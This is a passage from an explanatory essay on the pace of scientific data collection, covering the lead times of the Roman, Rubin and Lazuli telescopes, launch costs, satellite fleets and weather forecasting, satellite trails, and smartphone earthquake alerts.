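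A new kind of measurement can matter more than either. Wilkinson and colleagues list 17 major discoveries in radio astronomy and credit greater sensitivity for only two. Much more often, astronomers had observed at a new wavelength, seen finer detail or recorded faster changes. The Cambridge astronomers who discovered pulsars in 1967, for example, were surveying a large area of sky with equipment that could follow rapid changes in a signal. Sensitivity probably mattered more than this count suggests, because astronomers made most of the discoveries with the largest telescopes of their day. Eleven of the 17 discoveries did not result directly from theory, which favors measurement over reasoning in the dispute about intelligence and data.

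The first gravitational wave that LIGO detected, in 2015, lasted about a fifth of a second, and its recording takes up a few tens of kilobytes. Tyson expected Rubin to produce 30 terabytes of processed data every night, roughly a billion times as much. Yet the LIGO recording gave astronomers their first direct observation of two black holes merging.

Doubling times cannot capture this kind of advance, because a new type of instrument starts a new series. They also leave out discoveries made with ordinary equipment. Trimble gives the example of Cecilia Payne, who in the 1920s showed that stars consist mostly of hydrogen. She analyzed routine spectra at Harvard using the physicist Meghnad Saha's recent theory of how atoms lose electrons at high temperatures.

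## Large observatories: Roman, Rubin and Lazuli

Telescope mirrors have grown slowly partly because a large observatory can take decades to fund and build. An instrument's lead time is the number of years from its proposal to its first scientific data. The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, which NASA launched in August 2026, will have a lead time of a little over 16 years, counting from the year astronomers recommended it. The Rubin Observatory's lead time was about 30 years. The backers of Lazuli, a privately funded space telescope, say they can build it in three years. If they succeed, much of the usual lead time may be avoidable.

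### Roman

Every ten years, US astronomers publish a decadal survey, a report that ranks the projects they most want. The 2010 survey put Roman, then known as WFIRST, first among large space missions. The proposed telescope had a 1.5-meter mirror and was expected to cost $1.6 billion and launch in 2020. In 2012 the agency that runs US spy satellites gave NASA unused telescope hardware, and NASA redesigned the mission around a donated 2.4-meter mirror, as wide as Hubble's (Spaceflight Now's *Roman Space Telescope, NASA’s next ‘great observatory,’ poised for Sunday launch* (2026)).

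Formal design work on Roman began only in February 2016, after NASA's spending on the James Webb Space Telescope had passed its peak. The first Trump administration proposed canceling Roman in three consecutive budgets, but Congress funded it each time, according to SpaceNews' *NASA sets early September launch date for Roman Space Telescope*.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* (2021) that NASA set Roman's official cost and launch date in February 2020. The original launch date was October 2026. After the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the work, NASA moved it to May 2027 and set the total cost at $4.316 billion, including operations (GAO's *NASA*, 2026).

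Roman launched on August 30, 2026, according to The Planetary Society's *The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope has launched*. That was two months ahead of the original date and more than eight months ahead of the revised one, and the mission stayed within its revised cost. Compared with the 2010 proposal, Roman was six years late and cost 2.7 times as much before inflation, but the telescope is larger and has an extra instrument.

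The two comparisons differ because NASA commits to a date only after a project has completed its preliminary design, and auditors don't count the years before that as delay. The official date also includes spare time for problems, so a project with few problems will finish early. Only two of NASA's 18 major projects in development reported new delays in GAO's latest annual review, totaling two months.

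Roman's managers still did better than those of most large science missions. They told SpaceNews that a cost cap and early funding had helped. Getting more of the money early in the project let them deal with problems when they arose instead of waiting for the next year's budget.

After launch, Roman spent ten days drying out before its camera could be cooled, and engineers switched on the camera on September 11. The camera then took a test image with the first starlight to reach it (Kovac, *NASA’s Nancy Grace Roman Telescope glimpses its first cosmic light*). By early October, the team had also made a first observation with the coronagraph, which blocks a star's light so that astronomers can see planets beside it (Caltech, *NASA's Roman Space Telescope Takes First Coronagraph Instrument Observation* (2026)). NASA set December 7 as the release date for the first images made to show what the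 telescope can do (Jspace News, *Roman telescope's first images set for December 7* (2026)). NASA plans to begin science operations in January 2027.

### Rubin

Rubin was the 2010 survey's first choice among large ground-based projects, but the idea was already well over a decade old. LSST:UK (2026), the newsletter of the British astronomers taking part in Rubin, places Tony Tyson's original vision 30 years earlier. In 2008, gifts from the software developer Charles Simonyi and from Bill Gates helped the project start making its main mirror, six years before federal construction funding began. The mirror was finished in 2015.

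*Rubin Observatory Plans for an Early Science Program* (Guy, AlSayyad and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates of the final steps. Engineers first tested the telescope with a small camera, from October to December 2024. They installed the full camera in March 2025, and it first recorded light from the sky on April 15. The observatory released its first images to the public on June 23, and the project declared construction substantially complete on October 24. The ten-year survey began on June 29, 2026.

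Image quality was one reason for the wait. During trial surveys in 2025, stars looked more blurred than the atmosphere could explain, and the shape of the blur varied across the image. A large telescope bends slightly when it tilts or the temperature changes. Rubin therefore has active optics, a system that keeps adjusting its mirrors' shape and position, and engineers had to learn which adjustments to make.

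In May 2026 the telescope and camera were still adding too much blur for the survey to start, although LSST:UK reported steady progress. Engineers needed data taken under many conditions to work out the full corrections. They decided to collect some of these data during the survey's first year, because waiting for perfect images would have delayed the start further. The Department of Energy lists survey speed, reliability and accurate calibration as other factors in the decision to start.

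At the beginning of December 2026, Rubin's ten-year survey had been running for five months, and the observatory had been sending out alerts about changes in the sky since February. Rubin Observatory's *Early Science Program* (2026) projects the first full annual data release for the end of June 2028, because processing the first year's observations should take another year. In July 2026 the observatory released combined images and catalogs from its trial observations, but it held back the individual exposures until later in the year because its data system lacked bandwidth.

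### What could shorten each stage

The table divides Roman's lead time into stages and adds its planned survey.

| Stage | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the mission and waiting for funds | August 2010–February 2016 | 5.5 |
| Developing technology and preliminary design | February 2016–February 2020 | 4.0 |
| Final design, manufacture, assembly and testing | February 2020–June 2026 | 6.3 |
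| Preparing for launch | June–August 2026 | 0.2 |
| Commissioning | August 2026–January 2027 | 0.4 |
| Main survey | 2027–2032 | 5.0 |

AI could speed up the technical side of choosing a mission by comparing hundreds of designs, simulating what each would discover and estimating the costs, perhaps in weeks. But the Roman project spent most of its first five and a half years waiting for money. A donor with enough money can decide to fund a mission in a day, whereas governments set budgets annually, and a proposal that misses one decadal survey may wait ten years for the next. Political uncertainty adds to the delay. For example, NASA approved the budget and schedule for its contribution to a European Mars rover ten months late, in April 2026, because the White House had proposed canceling the project.

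Technology development is harder to speed up when nobody has yet built what the mission needs. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, which the 2021 decadal survey recommended, is meant to photograph planets like Earth around other stars. Such a planet is about ten billion times fainter than its star. The survey recommended several years of technology work before NASA committed to the mission, and projected a launch in the 2040s. Better design software could help teams reject poor designs before building them, and more money would let them build several prototypes at once. But the minimum time depends on how many rounds of building and testing the hardware needs. Some tests have to take place in space, such as the demonstration of Roman's coronagraph.

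Large mirrors take years to make because opticians repeatedly polish and measure the glass. Rubin's 8.4-meter mirror took seven years from casting to completion. Roman's mirror was donated but still needed reshaping and a new coating, and its contractor finished that work in 2020.

The Extremely Large Telescope's main mirror will have 798 segments, so factories can work on many of them at the same time. The project as a whole is still behind schedule. When the European Southern Observatory approved construction in 2014, it expected first light in 2024, but by 2025 the date had moved to March 2029. The telescope also needs an enormous dome and a moving steel structure, and crews have to assemble both on a remote mountaintop.

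Detectors and other specialized parts often come from only a few suppliers. GAO reports that one supplier for MUSE, a NASA spacecraft for observing the Sun, delivered late because it had put another customer first. The contractor planned some seven-day working weeks, but these could not make up all the lost time. Ordering parts earlier or paying for a second supplier would help more than extra design work. AI could improve a factory's yield, but the factory would still need enough machines and trained workers.

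Assembly and testing leave less room for parallel work because the one finished telescope can be in only one test chamber at a time. In August 2025, engineers put Roman's telescope, instruments and spacecraft into a chamber that reproduces the vacuum and temperatures of space. One of the main camera's 18 detectors could not transmit its data, so the team reprogrammed the electronics to bypass the fault. They also found microscopic ice on the detectors, which could have spoiled their calibration, and planned to clear it in space with periodic heating. AI might find and fix a software fault like the first in hours, but the team learned of both problems only by cooling the real hardware.

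Mistakes at this stage can cause long delays, as they did with Webb. It launched in December 2021, 90 months later than NASA had originally planned, according to GAO. Its cost rose from about $5 billion in NASA's 2009 plan to about $10 billion. An independent review in 2018 attributed roughly a year and a half of delay to three human errors. Technicians had cleaned valves with the wrong solvent, miswired a test so that too much voltage reached some sensors, and fitted fasteners that came loose when the spacecraft was shaken. AI systems that checked every procedure and inspected every step might have prevented some of these errors. Preventing such errors may be how AI could save the most time in construction, because repairs to a nearly finished telescope hold up everyone else.

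NASA could also use the labor. It lost nearly 22% of its civil servants in 2025, and officials on 25 of its 36 major projects told GAO that reduced staffing had affected the projects. AI can take over some of the engineering analysis and paperwork, but not yet the work of technicians who handle delicate hardware.

Launching Roman took only a small part of the project's time. The observatory left for the launch site in June and was in space by the end of August, so cheaper rockets would have affected its budget more than its schedule.

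Commissioning a space telescope is quick, but physical steps set a minimum time. Roman has to dry out, cool down and travel about 1.5 million kilometers, a journey of about three months. Rubin needed more than 14 months between the full camera's first light and the start of the survey. AI could have diagnosed the optics faster from each night's images, but it could not have produced clear nights or a wider range of temperatures. AI could do more to shorten the year of data processing that follows, through faster software and automated checks.

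Only building more telescopes can shorten the survey. Two copies of Rubin could collect ten years' worth of images in five, but the record would span only five years. Astronomers do not have to wait for the survey to end, however. Roman should survey more than 50 times as much sky in five years as Hubble has in 30, and SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Sets Launch Date for Roman Space Telescope* reports that Roman's propellant should last at least ten years.

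### Faster telescopes or more telescopes

A rough guess at a faster schedule for Roman is one year to choose and fund the mission, two to finish the preliminary design, and four to build and test the telescope. With launch preparation and commissioning unchanged, the lead time would have been 7.6 years instead of 16.4. About half of the saving comes from choosing and funding the mission sooner, which depends more on politics than on engineering. AI alone might therefore save four or five years, and only if suppliers and test facilities could keep up.

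A shorter lead time also does not mean more telescopes. If NASA can afford one large space telescope every ten years, halving the lead time brings the next one forward by about eight years, but NASA would still launch one per decade after that. To launch more often, it would need a bigger budget or cheaper telescopes.

A project that finishes sooner costs somewhat less, because it pays its staff for fewer years. It also frees money for the next project, as Roman's wait for Webb shows. But budgets can shrink too. SpaceNews reports that the White House's request for fiscal year 2027 would cut NASA's science funding by 47% and cancel more than 50 missions.

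### Lazuli

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organization of Wendy Schmidt and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced the Lazuli space telescope on January 7, 2026. Its 3.1-meter mirror will collect 70% more light than Hubble's. Pete Klupar, the project's executive director, promised to finish it in three years "for a ridiculously low price", according to the University of Arizona's *Former CEO of Google spearheads 4 next-gen telescopes* (2026). In October 2026, the launch was still planned for 2029 (Gough (2026), in *27 Exoplanet Targets for the World's First Private Space Telescope*).

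Universe Today's *Can Philanthropy Fast-Track a Flagship Telescope?* puts the cost at $500 million and says up to 80% of the telescope will be off-the-shelf components. The Schmidts can also accept a higher risk of failure than NASA, which has to answer for taxpayers' money. Klupar says having one funder avoids "analysis paralysis".

The claim is less extreme than a comparison with Roman's 16 years suggests. Lazuli's funders did not have to wait for a decadal survey or Congress. *The Lazuli Space Observatory* (Roy, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) presented the design in the month of the announcement, so some of the design work must have come earlier. The fairest comparison is with the six and a half years between Roman's official commitment and its launch. Lazuli's team would have to do similar work in less than half that time.

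There are good reasons to doubt the date. Universe Today gives the planned development time as three to five years and notes that leaders of commercial space companies often greatly underestimate how long projects will take. Off-the-shelf parts help only if the remaining 20% arrive on time, because one late component can delay the whole telescope. Late deliveries disrupted MUSE's schedule even though it is based on an earlier NASA spacecraft. Lazuli also has a demanding coronagraph, which is meant to dim starlight by a factor of up to ten million. Seeing an Earth-like planet beside a Sun-like star needs a thousand times more suppression, but the coronagraph would still be a useful test of technology for the Habitable Worlds Observatory.

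Scientific American's *The First-Ever Private Space Telescope Could Launch before Decade's End* reports that some astronomers were also concerned about who would have access to the telescope and whether private money would encourage further cuts in public funding. Schmidt Sciences says it will make the data broadly available and is not trying to replace NASA. It is also paying for three ground-based arrays, each combining many small, fairly cheap components, and wants all four projects to be producing science by 2029.

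Lazuli is mainly a test of what a single funder, a tolerance for risk and ready-made parts can achieve. If it launches on time and works, this will suggest that institutions, rather than a shortage of engineering skill, account for much of the usual lead time. Changing how large telescopes are funded would then speed them up more than AI would. A delay would not make the project a failure. If the build takes six years instead of three, Lazuli will launch in early 2032, and will have taken about as long as Roman did from commitment to launch. At $500 million, it would cost about a ninth of Roman's total, which also covers five years of operations.

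## Cheap launch and satellite constellations

Roman and Rubin are each one of a kind, so their builders could not spread the design cost over many copies. Some Earth-observing instruments are small enough for a factory to produce by the hundred, and cheaper rockets have made it affordable to launch them in batches and replace them every few years. Some kinds of data now accumulate faster as a result, such as frequent photographs of the land and temperature profiles of the atmosphere. Measurements that need a large mirror or decades of stable calibration have benefited much less. Satellites of all kinds now leave trails in most images from one NASA space telescope.

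### Launch prices

Launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit, which extends to about 2,000 km above the ground, cost roughly $54,000 on the Space Shuttle, according to Orbital Radar's *How Much Does It Cost to Launch a Rocket?*. Prices fell from a historical average of about $18,500 per kilogram to $2,700 on the first version of the Falcon 9 rocket and $1,400 on the larger Falcon Heavy, according to SpaceX's 2026 prospectus, cited in Contrary Research's *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*.

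Falcon 9's price has not fallen since, at least before adjusting for inflation. SpaceX's 2026 list price for a dedicated launch is $74 million, according to New Space Economy, or about $3,400 per kilogram at the maximum load of 22,000 kg. The rocket can lift that much only if SpaceX discards the booster instead of landing it. Customers with small satellites can share a rocket starting at about $6,000 per kilogram, with a minimum of around 50 kg, so the cheapest place costs about $300,000. SpaceX claims its Starship rocket could cut the cost of reaching orbit by 99% or more.

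Launch is a small part of the cost of a large science mission. NASA's launch contract for Roman was worth about $255 million, or 6% of the mission's total cost. The share was about 20% for SPHEREx, a $488 million infrared space telescope that NASA launched in March 2025, and about a third for CYGNSS, a $157 million fleet of eight small satellites that measure ocean winds.

A free launch would therefore have cut Roman's cost by only 6%. Cheap launch can save more money indirectly. If a failed satellite is easy to replace, engineers can use ordinary parts, include fewer backups and test less, much as Lazuli's backers plan to do with a single large telescope.

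### Two fleets of small satellites

Planet, a company in San Francisco, photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day with more than 100 satellites called Doves. The two US Landsat satellites together pass over each place every eight days, and Europe's pair of Sentinel-2 satellites every five. Each Dove weighs about 5 kg and lasts around three years. In February 2017 a single Indian rocket carried 88 of them, and in 2018 Planet said its factory could build up to 40 a week.

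Daily images are most useful for things that change within days and for places that are often cloudy. Sarah Cooley and colleagues, for example, used Dove images from the summer of 2017 to track the areas of more than 85,000 lakes in northern North America. Satellites that pass over once a week or less, often when it is cloudy, would have missed many of the changes.

The CYGNSS satellites weigh about 29 kg each and pick up GPS microwave signals that have bounced off the sea. Wind roughens the water and scatters the signal, so a weaker reflection means a stronger wind. The signals also pass through the heavy rain of a hurricane. The typical gap between measurements of the same place in the tropics is about three hours. The error in measured wind speed is about 1.4 meters per second in winds below 20 meters per second and about 17% in stronger winds, which would be 8 or 9 meters per second in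 a severe hurricane.

NASA selected CYGNSS in 2012 and launched it about four and a half years later, in December 2016. NASA planned for two years of operation, but seven of the eight satellites were still working more than seven years after launch.

### Temperature from bent radio signals

Spire, another American company, operates more than 100 small satellites that can together measure up to 10,000 profiles of the atmosphere a day, according to its own researchers (Bathmann, Zupanski and colleagues, 2024, *The impacts of ROMEX data on Spire’s Operational Deterministic Global Forecasts*). The satellites use radio occultation, a method that relies on signals from navigation satellites such as GPS.

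A receiver in low orbit tracks a navigation satellite as it sets behind the Earth. The signal passes through deeper and deeper layers of air, which bend and delay it, and the receiver records how the delay changes. Software uses these changes and the positions of the two satellites to calculate how much the signal bent at each height. One setting or rising gives a profile from the upper atmosphere almost to the ground.

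The bending reveals the air's refractivity (N), a measure of how much the air slows the signal. In dry air, with pressure P in hectopascals and temperature T in kelvin:

N = 77.6 × P/T

The density of dry air is also proportional to P/T, so refractivity gives the density at each height. Adding up the weight of the air above a given height gives the pressure there, and the equation then gives the temperature. For example, if the pressure is 100 hectopascals and N is 35.3, the temperature is 77.6 × 100/35.3, or about 220 kelvin (−53 °C). Nearer the ground, water vapor also slows the signal, so forecasters need other information to separate moisture from temperature.

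The method suits small satellites because it depends on precise timing rather than a large lens or antenna. It also works through cloud and rain. *Impact of high-volume GNSS Radio Occultation data* (Christophersen, Ruston and Tyndall, 2026) estimated how much each group of satellites had reduced errors in the US Navy's 24-hour forecasts. Spire's satellites contributed the most in total because they supplied the most data. Per profile, most satellites were about equally useful, whether commercial or government, but profiles from COSMIC-2, a group of six larger US–Taiwanese satellites, were the most valuable. Each COSMIC-2 satellite also delivers about 1,000 profiles a day, roughly ten times the average for a Spire satellite.

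### How much more data improves forecasts

From September to November 2022, companies and space agencies pooled their data for an experiment called ROMEX. It provided about 35,000 profiles a day, roughly three times as many as weather centers normally used.

At first, the extra data made some forecasts worse. Bowler and Lewis (2026) of the UK's Met Office, in *Experiments with a large number of GNSS-RO observations through the ROMEX collaboration*, traced the problem to heights between 7 and 30 km, where the measured bending differed from the forecasting system's calculated value by only about 0.05%. The system reduced this mismatch by adjusting its estimate of the air lower down, which biased its forecasts. After much experimentation, the researchers changed two constants in the refractivity formula, by 0.05% and 3.5%, and the same data then improved the forecasts substantially.

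The US Navy had the same experience. Uncorrected ROMEX data worsened its forecasts of the heights at which the air reaches given pressures, by more than 3% in most regions, but corrected data improved them by more than 3% in many regions. The most effective correction adjusts the observations toward the Navy's own model, so it may hide the model's errors.

If all the observations share an error, adding more of them increases its effect on the forecast, because the forecasting system gives more weight to the data as a whole. Capable AI could help by quickly testing many possible corrections.

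Even without such problems, returns diminish. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Study of Increased Radio Occultation Observations during the ROMEX Period*, ran a US forecast model with 8,000, 20,000 and 35,000 profiles a day. Forecasts up to five days ahead improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of profiles, so each doubling added about the same benefit. In the preprint of the Met Office study, Bowler and Lewis (2025), *Experiments with large number of GNSS-RO observations through the ROMEX collaboration*, each doubling reduced the average forecast error by about 0.4% measured against direct observations, and by about 0.7% measured against ECMWF's estimates of the weather.

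On that basis, going from 8,000 to 32,000 profiles a day would cut errors by about 1%, and another cut of that size would take 128,000. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit was ending at 35,000. The Met Office got its best overall results with 20,000, but the satellites it left out of that set may have supplied less useful data. Bowler and Lewis found that about 20,000 profiles from a different mix of satellites helped less.

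Weather centers typically received 8,000 to 12,000 profiles a day at the time of ROMEX, and about 19,400 were available by April 2026. If the counts are comparable, the number has been doubling every three to five years, faster than the eight-year doubling of the observations used in ERA5. This growth could continue even without more satellites, because weather agencies still leave a large portion of the companies' profiles unbought, according to Zhang and colleagues.

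### What numbers cannot buy

A lens blurs fine detail because light waves spread out slightly as they pass through it, an effect called diffraction. The smallest angle that a lens can resolve, in radians, is:

angle = 1.22 × λ/D

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the lens. For green light with a wavelength of 550 billionths of a meter and a lens 10 cm wide, the angle is 6.7 millionths of a radian, or 3.4 meters on the ground from a height of 500 km. A Dove's body is about 10 cm wide, so its images can show a house but not the shape of a car. Seeing details of 1 meter takes a lens about 34 cm wide. The WorldView-3 satellite, which photographs details of around 30 to 40 cm, has a telescope 1.1 meters wide and weighs 2.8 tonnes.

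A hundred small satellites take more pictures than one, but each picture has the same blur. Combining many images reduces noise and can recover detail lost to coarse pixels. It can't restore detail that diffraction has removed from all of them, although an AI system may fill in plausible detail based on the cars and roofs in its training images.

The limit is much more severe at longer wavelengths. A microwave instrument with a 10 cm antenna, measuring temperature at a wavelength of 2.5 mm, would resolve only details larger than about 15 km from the same height. Imaging radars overcome this limit by combining echoes collected along their path to imitate a much longer antenna, but they need far more power than a camera.

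Calibration is another weakness of small satellites. Each Dove has a slightly different camera, so a field may seem to change color between two days only because different satellites photographed it. Planet corrects for this partly by comparing its images with those of Landsat and Sentinel-2, which carry their own calibration equipment. Its fleet therefore adds frequent images to the government satellites' record but depends on them for accuracy.

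Short lifetimes make long records harder to keep. A fleet of 100 satellites that each last three years needs about 33 replacements a year to stay the same size. Over thirty years, operators would replace the whole fleet about ten times, and researchers would have to make sure no replacement had introduced a false trend. Landsat's record goes back to 1972 and involves far fewer instrument changes.

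Scientists may also lack access to the data. Landsat and Sentinel-2 images are free to everyone, but companies sell most of theirs under licenses that restrict sharing. ROMEX needed separate agreements to obtain profiles that existing government licenses did not cover, and its users must also sign a license. These restrictions matter more as AI improves, because an AI system cannot search data that its users are not allowed to access.

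### Trails in telescope images

The number of active satellites grew from about 750 in 2000 to 15,000 in early 2026 (Borlaff, Marcum and colleagues, 2026, *SPHEREx confirms predictions for artificial satellite trail pollution in Low Earth Orbit*). Most of the recent growth comes from internet constellations such as SpaceX's Starlink, and Earth-observation fleets are a small part of the total. Satellites reflect sunlight, so one that crosses a telescope's view during an exposure leaves a bright line in the image.

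Borlaff and colleagues inspected 6,000 SPHEREx images from May to September 2025 by eye and found satellite trails in 73.3% of them. The average was 2.18 trails per image, compared with 2.19 in their updated simulation. SPHEREx images are especially likely to contain trails because each covers a strip of sky 11 degrees long. For Hubble, which has a far smaller field of view, the simulated share of images with trails was about 8% at 2025 satellite numbers.

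The damage is smaller than these percentages suggest, because a trail usually ruins only a thin strip of the image. *Satellite Streaks in HETDEX* (Mentuch Cooper, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,778 observations taken with a 10-meter telescope in Texas between 2017 and 2024. Streaks appeared in 7.3% of them, and in more than 20% in some months of 2023 and 2024, but they covered only 0.09% of the surveyed area. Losing that share of a ten-year survey is like losing about three nights. Only 35% of the objects the researchers identified had been launched since 2010. The rest were older spacecraft, spent rockets and debris.

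Future losses could be much larger. In a December 2025 *Nature* study, Borlaff, Marcum and Howell projected that 560,000 planned satellites would leave trails in 39.6% of Hubble's images and about 96% of those from three other space telescopes, as Nature Asia reports. They later corrected the results for one of the three, the planned European telescope ARRAKIHS, because they had assumed it would point much closer to the Earth's edge than it will. Sparkles' *Simulations* (2026), the project's own site, now gives an average of about 3 trails per ARRAKIHS image instead of 69, though 92% of images would still have at least one.

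Since then, companies have proposed many more satellites, including a million orbital data centers from SpaceX. If all the proposals went ahead, there would be about 1.84 million objects in orbit. Borlaff and colleagues calculate that satellite trails would then cover about 9% of Hubble's average image and 15% of SPHEREx's. For Hubble, that would be like losing a month of observing every year. Many of these satellites may never fly, since a company can file a proposal long before it has the money to build anything.

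AI can find trails and mark the affected pixels, and the Texas survey already used image-classification software for this. But it cannot recover a faint galaxy hidden behind a bright trail, and a brief event may end before a telescope can observe it again. Earlier studies projected that constellations of 26,000 to 48,000 satellites would affect about 20% of the Rubin Observatory's images at midnight and 30% to 80% near twilight, when astronomers look for asteroids close to the Sun.

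Satellites also interfere with radio astronomy. They are among the brightest objects that low-frequency radio telescopes detect. Besides transmitting signals, they leak radio noise from their electronics and reflect FM broadcasts from the ground. SpaceX and the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory have developed a system that steers satellites' beams away from a telescope or briefly switches the beams off, but it does not stop the leaks or reflections.

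SpaceX has also tried darker coatings and sunshades on Starlink satellites. Borlaff and colleagues say larger designs largely cancel the benefit. Some new satellites have an area of 125 square meters, compared with 26 for an older Starlink model. Darker surfaces may also get hotter and so appear brighter in infrared images. Satellites orbiting below the space telescopes would stay out of view, but their emissions at lower altitudes could affect the ozone layer. The International Astronomical Union's center for protecting dark skies has recommended both lower orbits and less reflective surfaces, but no single authority regulates the satellites in orbit, according to Physics Today's *As satellite population surges so does the impact on astronomy*.

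## Phones and fiber-optic cables as sensors

Billions of smartphones and more than a million kilometers of seafloor cable are already in place, whereas even the smallest satellite takes months or years to build and launch. New software can turn the phones into instruments, and a box of electronics at one end can do the same for a cable. Google began working on earthquake detection with Android phones around 2019. According to *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), the first alerts from phone detections went out in New Zealand and Greece in April 2021, and the system covered 98 countries by the end of 2023. *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google extended it to more than 200 countries and regions in October 2026. By comparison, the two main global seismic research networks have 180 stations.

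Phones and fiber-optic cables are cheap sensors for scientists because other people have already paid for them. But they are much noisier than scientific instruments, and nobody chose their positions with science in mind.

### MyShake

Every smartphone contains an accelerometer, a motion sensor that lets the phone turn its screen the right way up. In *MyShake*, Kong, Allen and colleagues (2016) tested whether this sensor could detect earthquakes. They left several phones in a quiet basement for a month to measure their noise floor, the level below which a signal is lost in noise. All the phones could record a magnitude 5 earthquake within 10 km, and newer models could pick up some of the shaking from a magnitude 3.5. On a shaking table, loose phones recorded the motion well until the sideways acceleration reached about 0.3 g, or 30% of the acceleration of gravity. Then they began to slide,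 which made strong shaking look weaker than it was.

The harder problem was to distinguish earthquake shaking from the everyday movement of a phone in somebody's pocket. The researchers trained a small neural network to classify two-second stretches of motion by their strength and frequency. It recognized 98% of earthquake records from within 10 km of the earthquake, although these were seismometer records that the team had degraded to phone quality. It also rejected 93% of everyday motions.

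A phone moves all day, so a 7% error rate would produce too many false alarms if the system relied on a single phone. The MyShake server therefore declared an earthquake only if more than 60% of the active phones within a 10 km radius had triggered. If ten phones are active and each independently has a 7% chance of a false trigger at a given moment, the chance that seven or more will trigger together is less than one in a million.

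MyShake, an app that people had to install, began with 75 phones in November 2014. It has since become one of the channels for California's official earthquake warnings, according to Temblor's *Crowdsourcing Earthquake Early Warning Systems*. Richard Allen, the Berkeley seismologist who helped create MyShake, later worked on Google's system, which is on by default in most Android phones.

### From a shaking phone to an alert

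An earthquake sends two main kinds of waves through the ground. P-waves travel at about 6 km per second and do little damage. S-waves, which cause most of the shaking, travel at about half that speed. When a P-wave reaches a phone that is lying still, the phone's software detects the sudden acceleration and sends the measurement and an approximate location to Google's servers.

The servers compare messages from many phones and search for a place and time of origin that would explain them all. Thunder can also shake phones across a wide area, but it spreads at the speed of sound in air, far more slowly than a seismic wave. When an earthquake fits the messages well enough, the servers estimate its magnitude and where the ground will shake. People who can expect light shaking get a "Be Aware" notification. Where shaking may be damaging, a "Take Action" alert fills the screen and sounds an alarm.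 The estimates change as more phones respond.

Android's alerts warn people of an earthquake that has already begun rather than predicting one. In April 2025 a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara, about 75 km from Istanbul, and the first alert went out 8 seconds after it started. By then the S-waves, traveling at 3.3 km per second, had covered about 26 km, so people within that distance got no warning before the waves arrived. The S-waves took about 23 seconds to reach Istanbul, so people there had roughly 15 seconds of warning. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that the phones detected this earthquake faster than traditional stations could because there were so many phones along the coast.

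In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Allen and colleagues evaluated the system's first three years. It detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month, with magnitudes from 1.9 to 7.8, and sent alerts for about 60 of them, according to Dumé (2025), in *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes*. Particle.news' *Android Phones Rival Seismometers in Global Earthquake Warning Network* reports that the network has 2.3 billion devices and has detected more than 11,000 earthquakes. Only three of the 1,279 events that had led to alerts by March 2024 were false. Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones* said that storms and other vibrations that shake many phones at once can cause false alerts. The phones' errors are then not independent, so requiring many phones to agree gives less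 protection.

The typical error in the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years, an accuracy that Stogaitis says is similar to that of conventional networks. Each whole step in magnitude means about ten times as much ground motion, so an error of 0.25 corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in ground motion. The timing of the alerts is less impressive. Of about 1.5 million people who answered a voluntary survey, 36% said the alert came before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% after it.

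### The 2023 failure in Turkey

The system did much worse than its median error in the most destructive earthquakes of the period. On February 6, 2023, two earthquakes in southeastern Turkey killed more than 55,000 people. The first had a magnitude of 7.8, but Google's system estimated it at 4.5 to 4.9, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. An earthquake of magnitude 7.8 releases more than 20,000 times as much energy as one of 4.9. For the first earthquake, Google sent only 469 Take Action alerts. About half a million people got the quieter notification, which would not have woken them at 4:17 in the morning. Google sent 8,158 Take Action alerts for the second earthquake, later that day.

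Kong and colleagues warned in 2016 that magnitude estimates based on the strongest shaking level off in very large earthquakes. They suggested also using the size of the area that shakes strongly. But the estimates usually level off at much higher magnitudes, so this probably doesn't explain an estimate below 5. Google's researchers blamed limitations in their detection algorithms.

They changed the algorithm and reran it on data from the first earthquake. In the rerun, the system produced 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million lower-level alerts, and its magnitude estimate reached 7.4 after 24 seconds. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* describes how a separate phone network, the Earthquake Network app, gave up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking during the actual earthquake. The phones in Turkey had therefore collected enough data for a useful warning, and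 the original system failed mainly in how it analyzed that data.

The rerun makes the new algorithm look better than it is, because its designers already knew the right answer. Even a perfect algorithm would have needed time, since a large earthquake grows as the break spreads along a fault, and its final magnitude is hard to know until the break is complete. After 24 seconds, S-waves had traveled about 80 km.

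A fairer test came on June 24, 2026, when earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela 39 seconds apart. Phones sensed the first waves within three seconds, and the first warnings followed six seconds later, according to The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026). The system treated the two earthquakes as a single large one and sent 11.4 million alerts, including nearly 1.4 million Take Action alerts. Some magnitude estimates were still too low when people received them. The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) describes screenshots that gave a magnitude of 6.2.

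More than 2,000 people died. Simon (2026) says in *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* that the alerts saved perhaps several hundred lives, but nobody has a firm count. The best evidence is video recordings that show alerts arriving 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking, according to Mostafa Mousavi, a seismologist who works on the system (Harvard EPS, *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, 2026).

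Conventional warning systems have also had few such tests. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* that large earthquakes near big cities are rare, so it is uncertain how well any system will perform. More phones would not make up for this shortage of independent samples.

### How a fiber becomes a row of sensors

Distributed acoustic sensing (DAS) turns an ordinary fiber-optic cable into thousands of vibration sensors. An instrument at one end, the interrogator, sends laser pulses down the fiber, and tiny irregularities in the glass scatter a little of the light back. The interrogator uses the delay of each echo to work out where along the fiber it came from. Light travels about 200,000 km per second in glass, so an echo from 10 m farther along arrives a tenth of a microsecond later.

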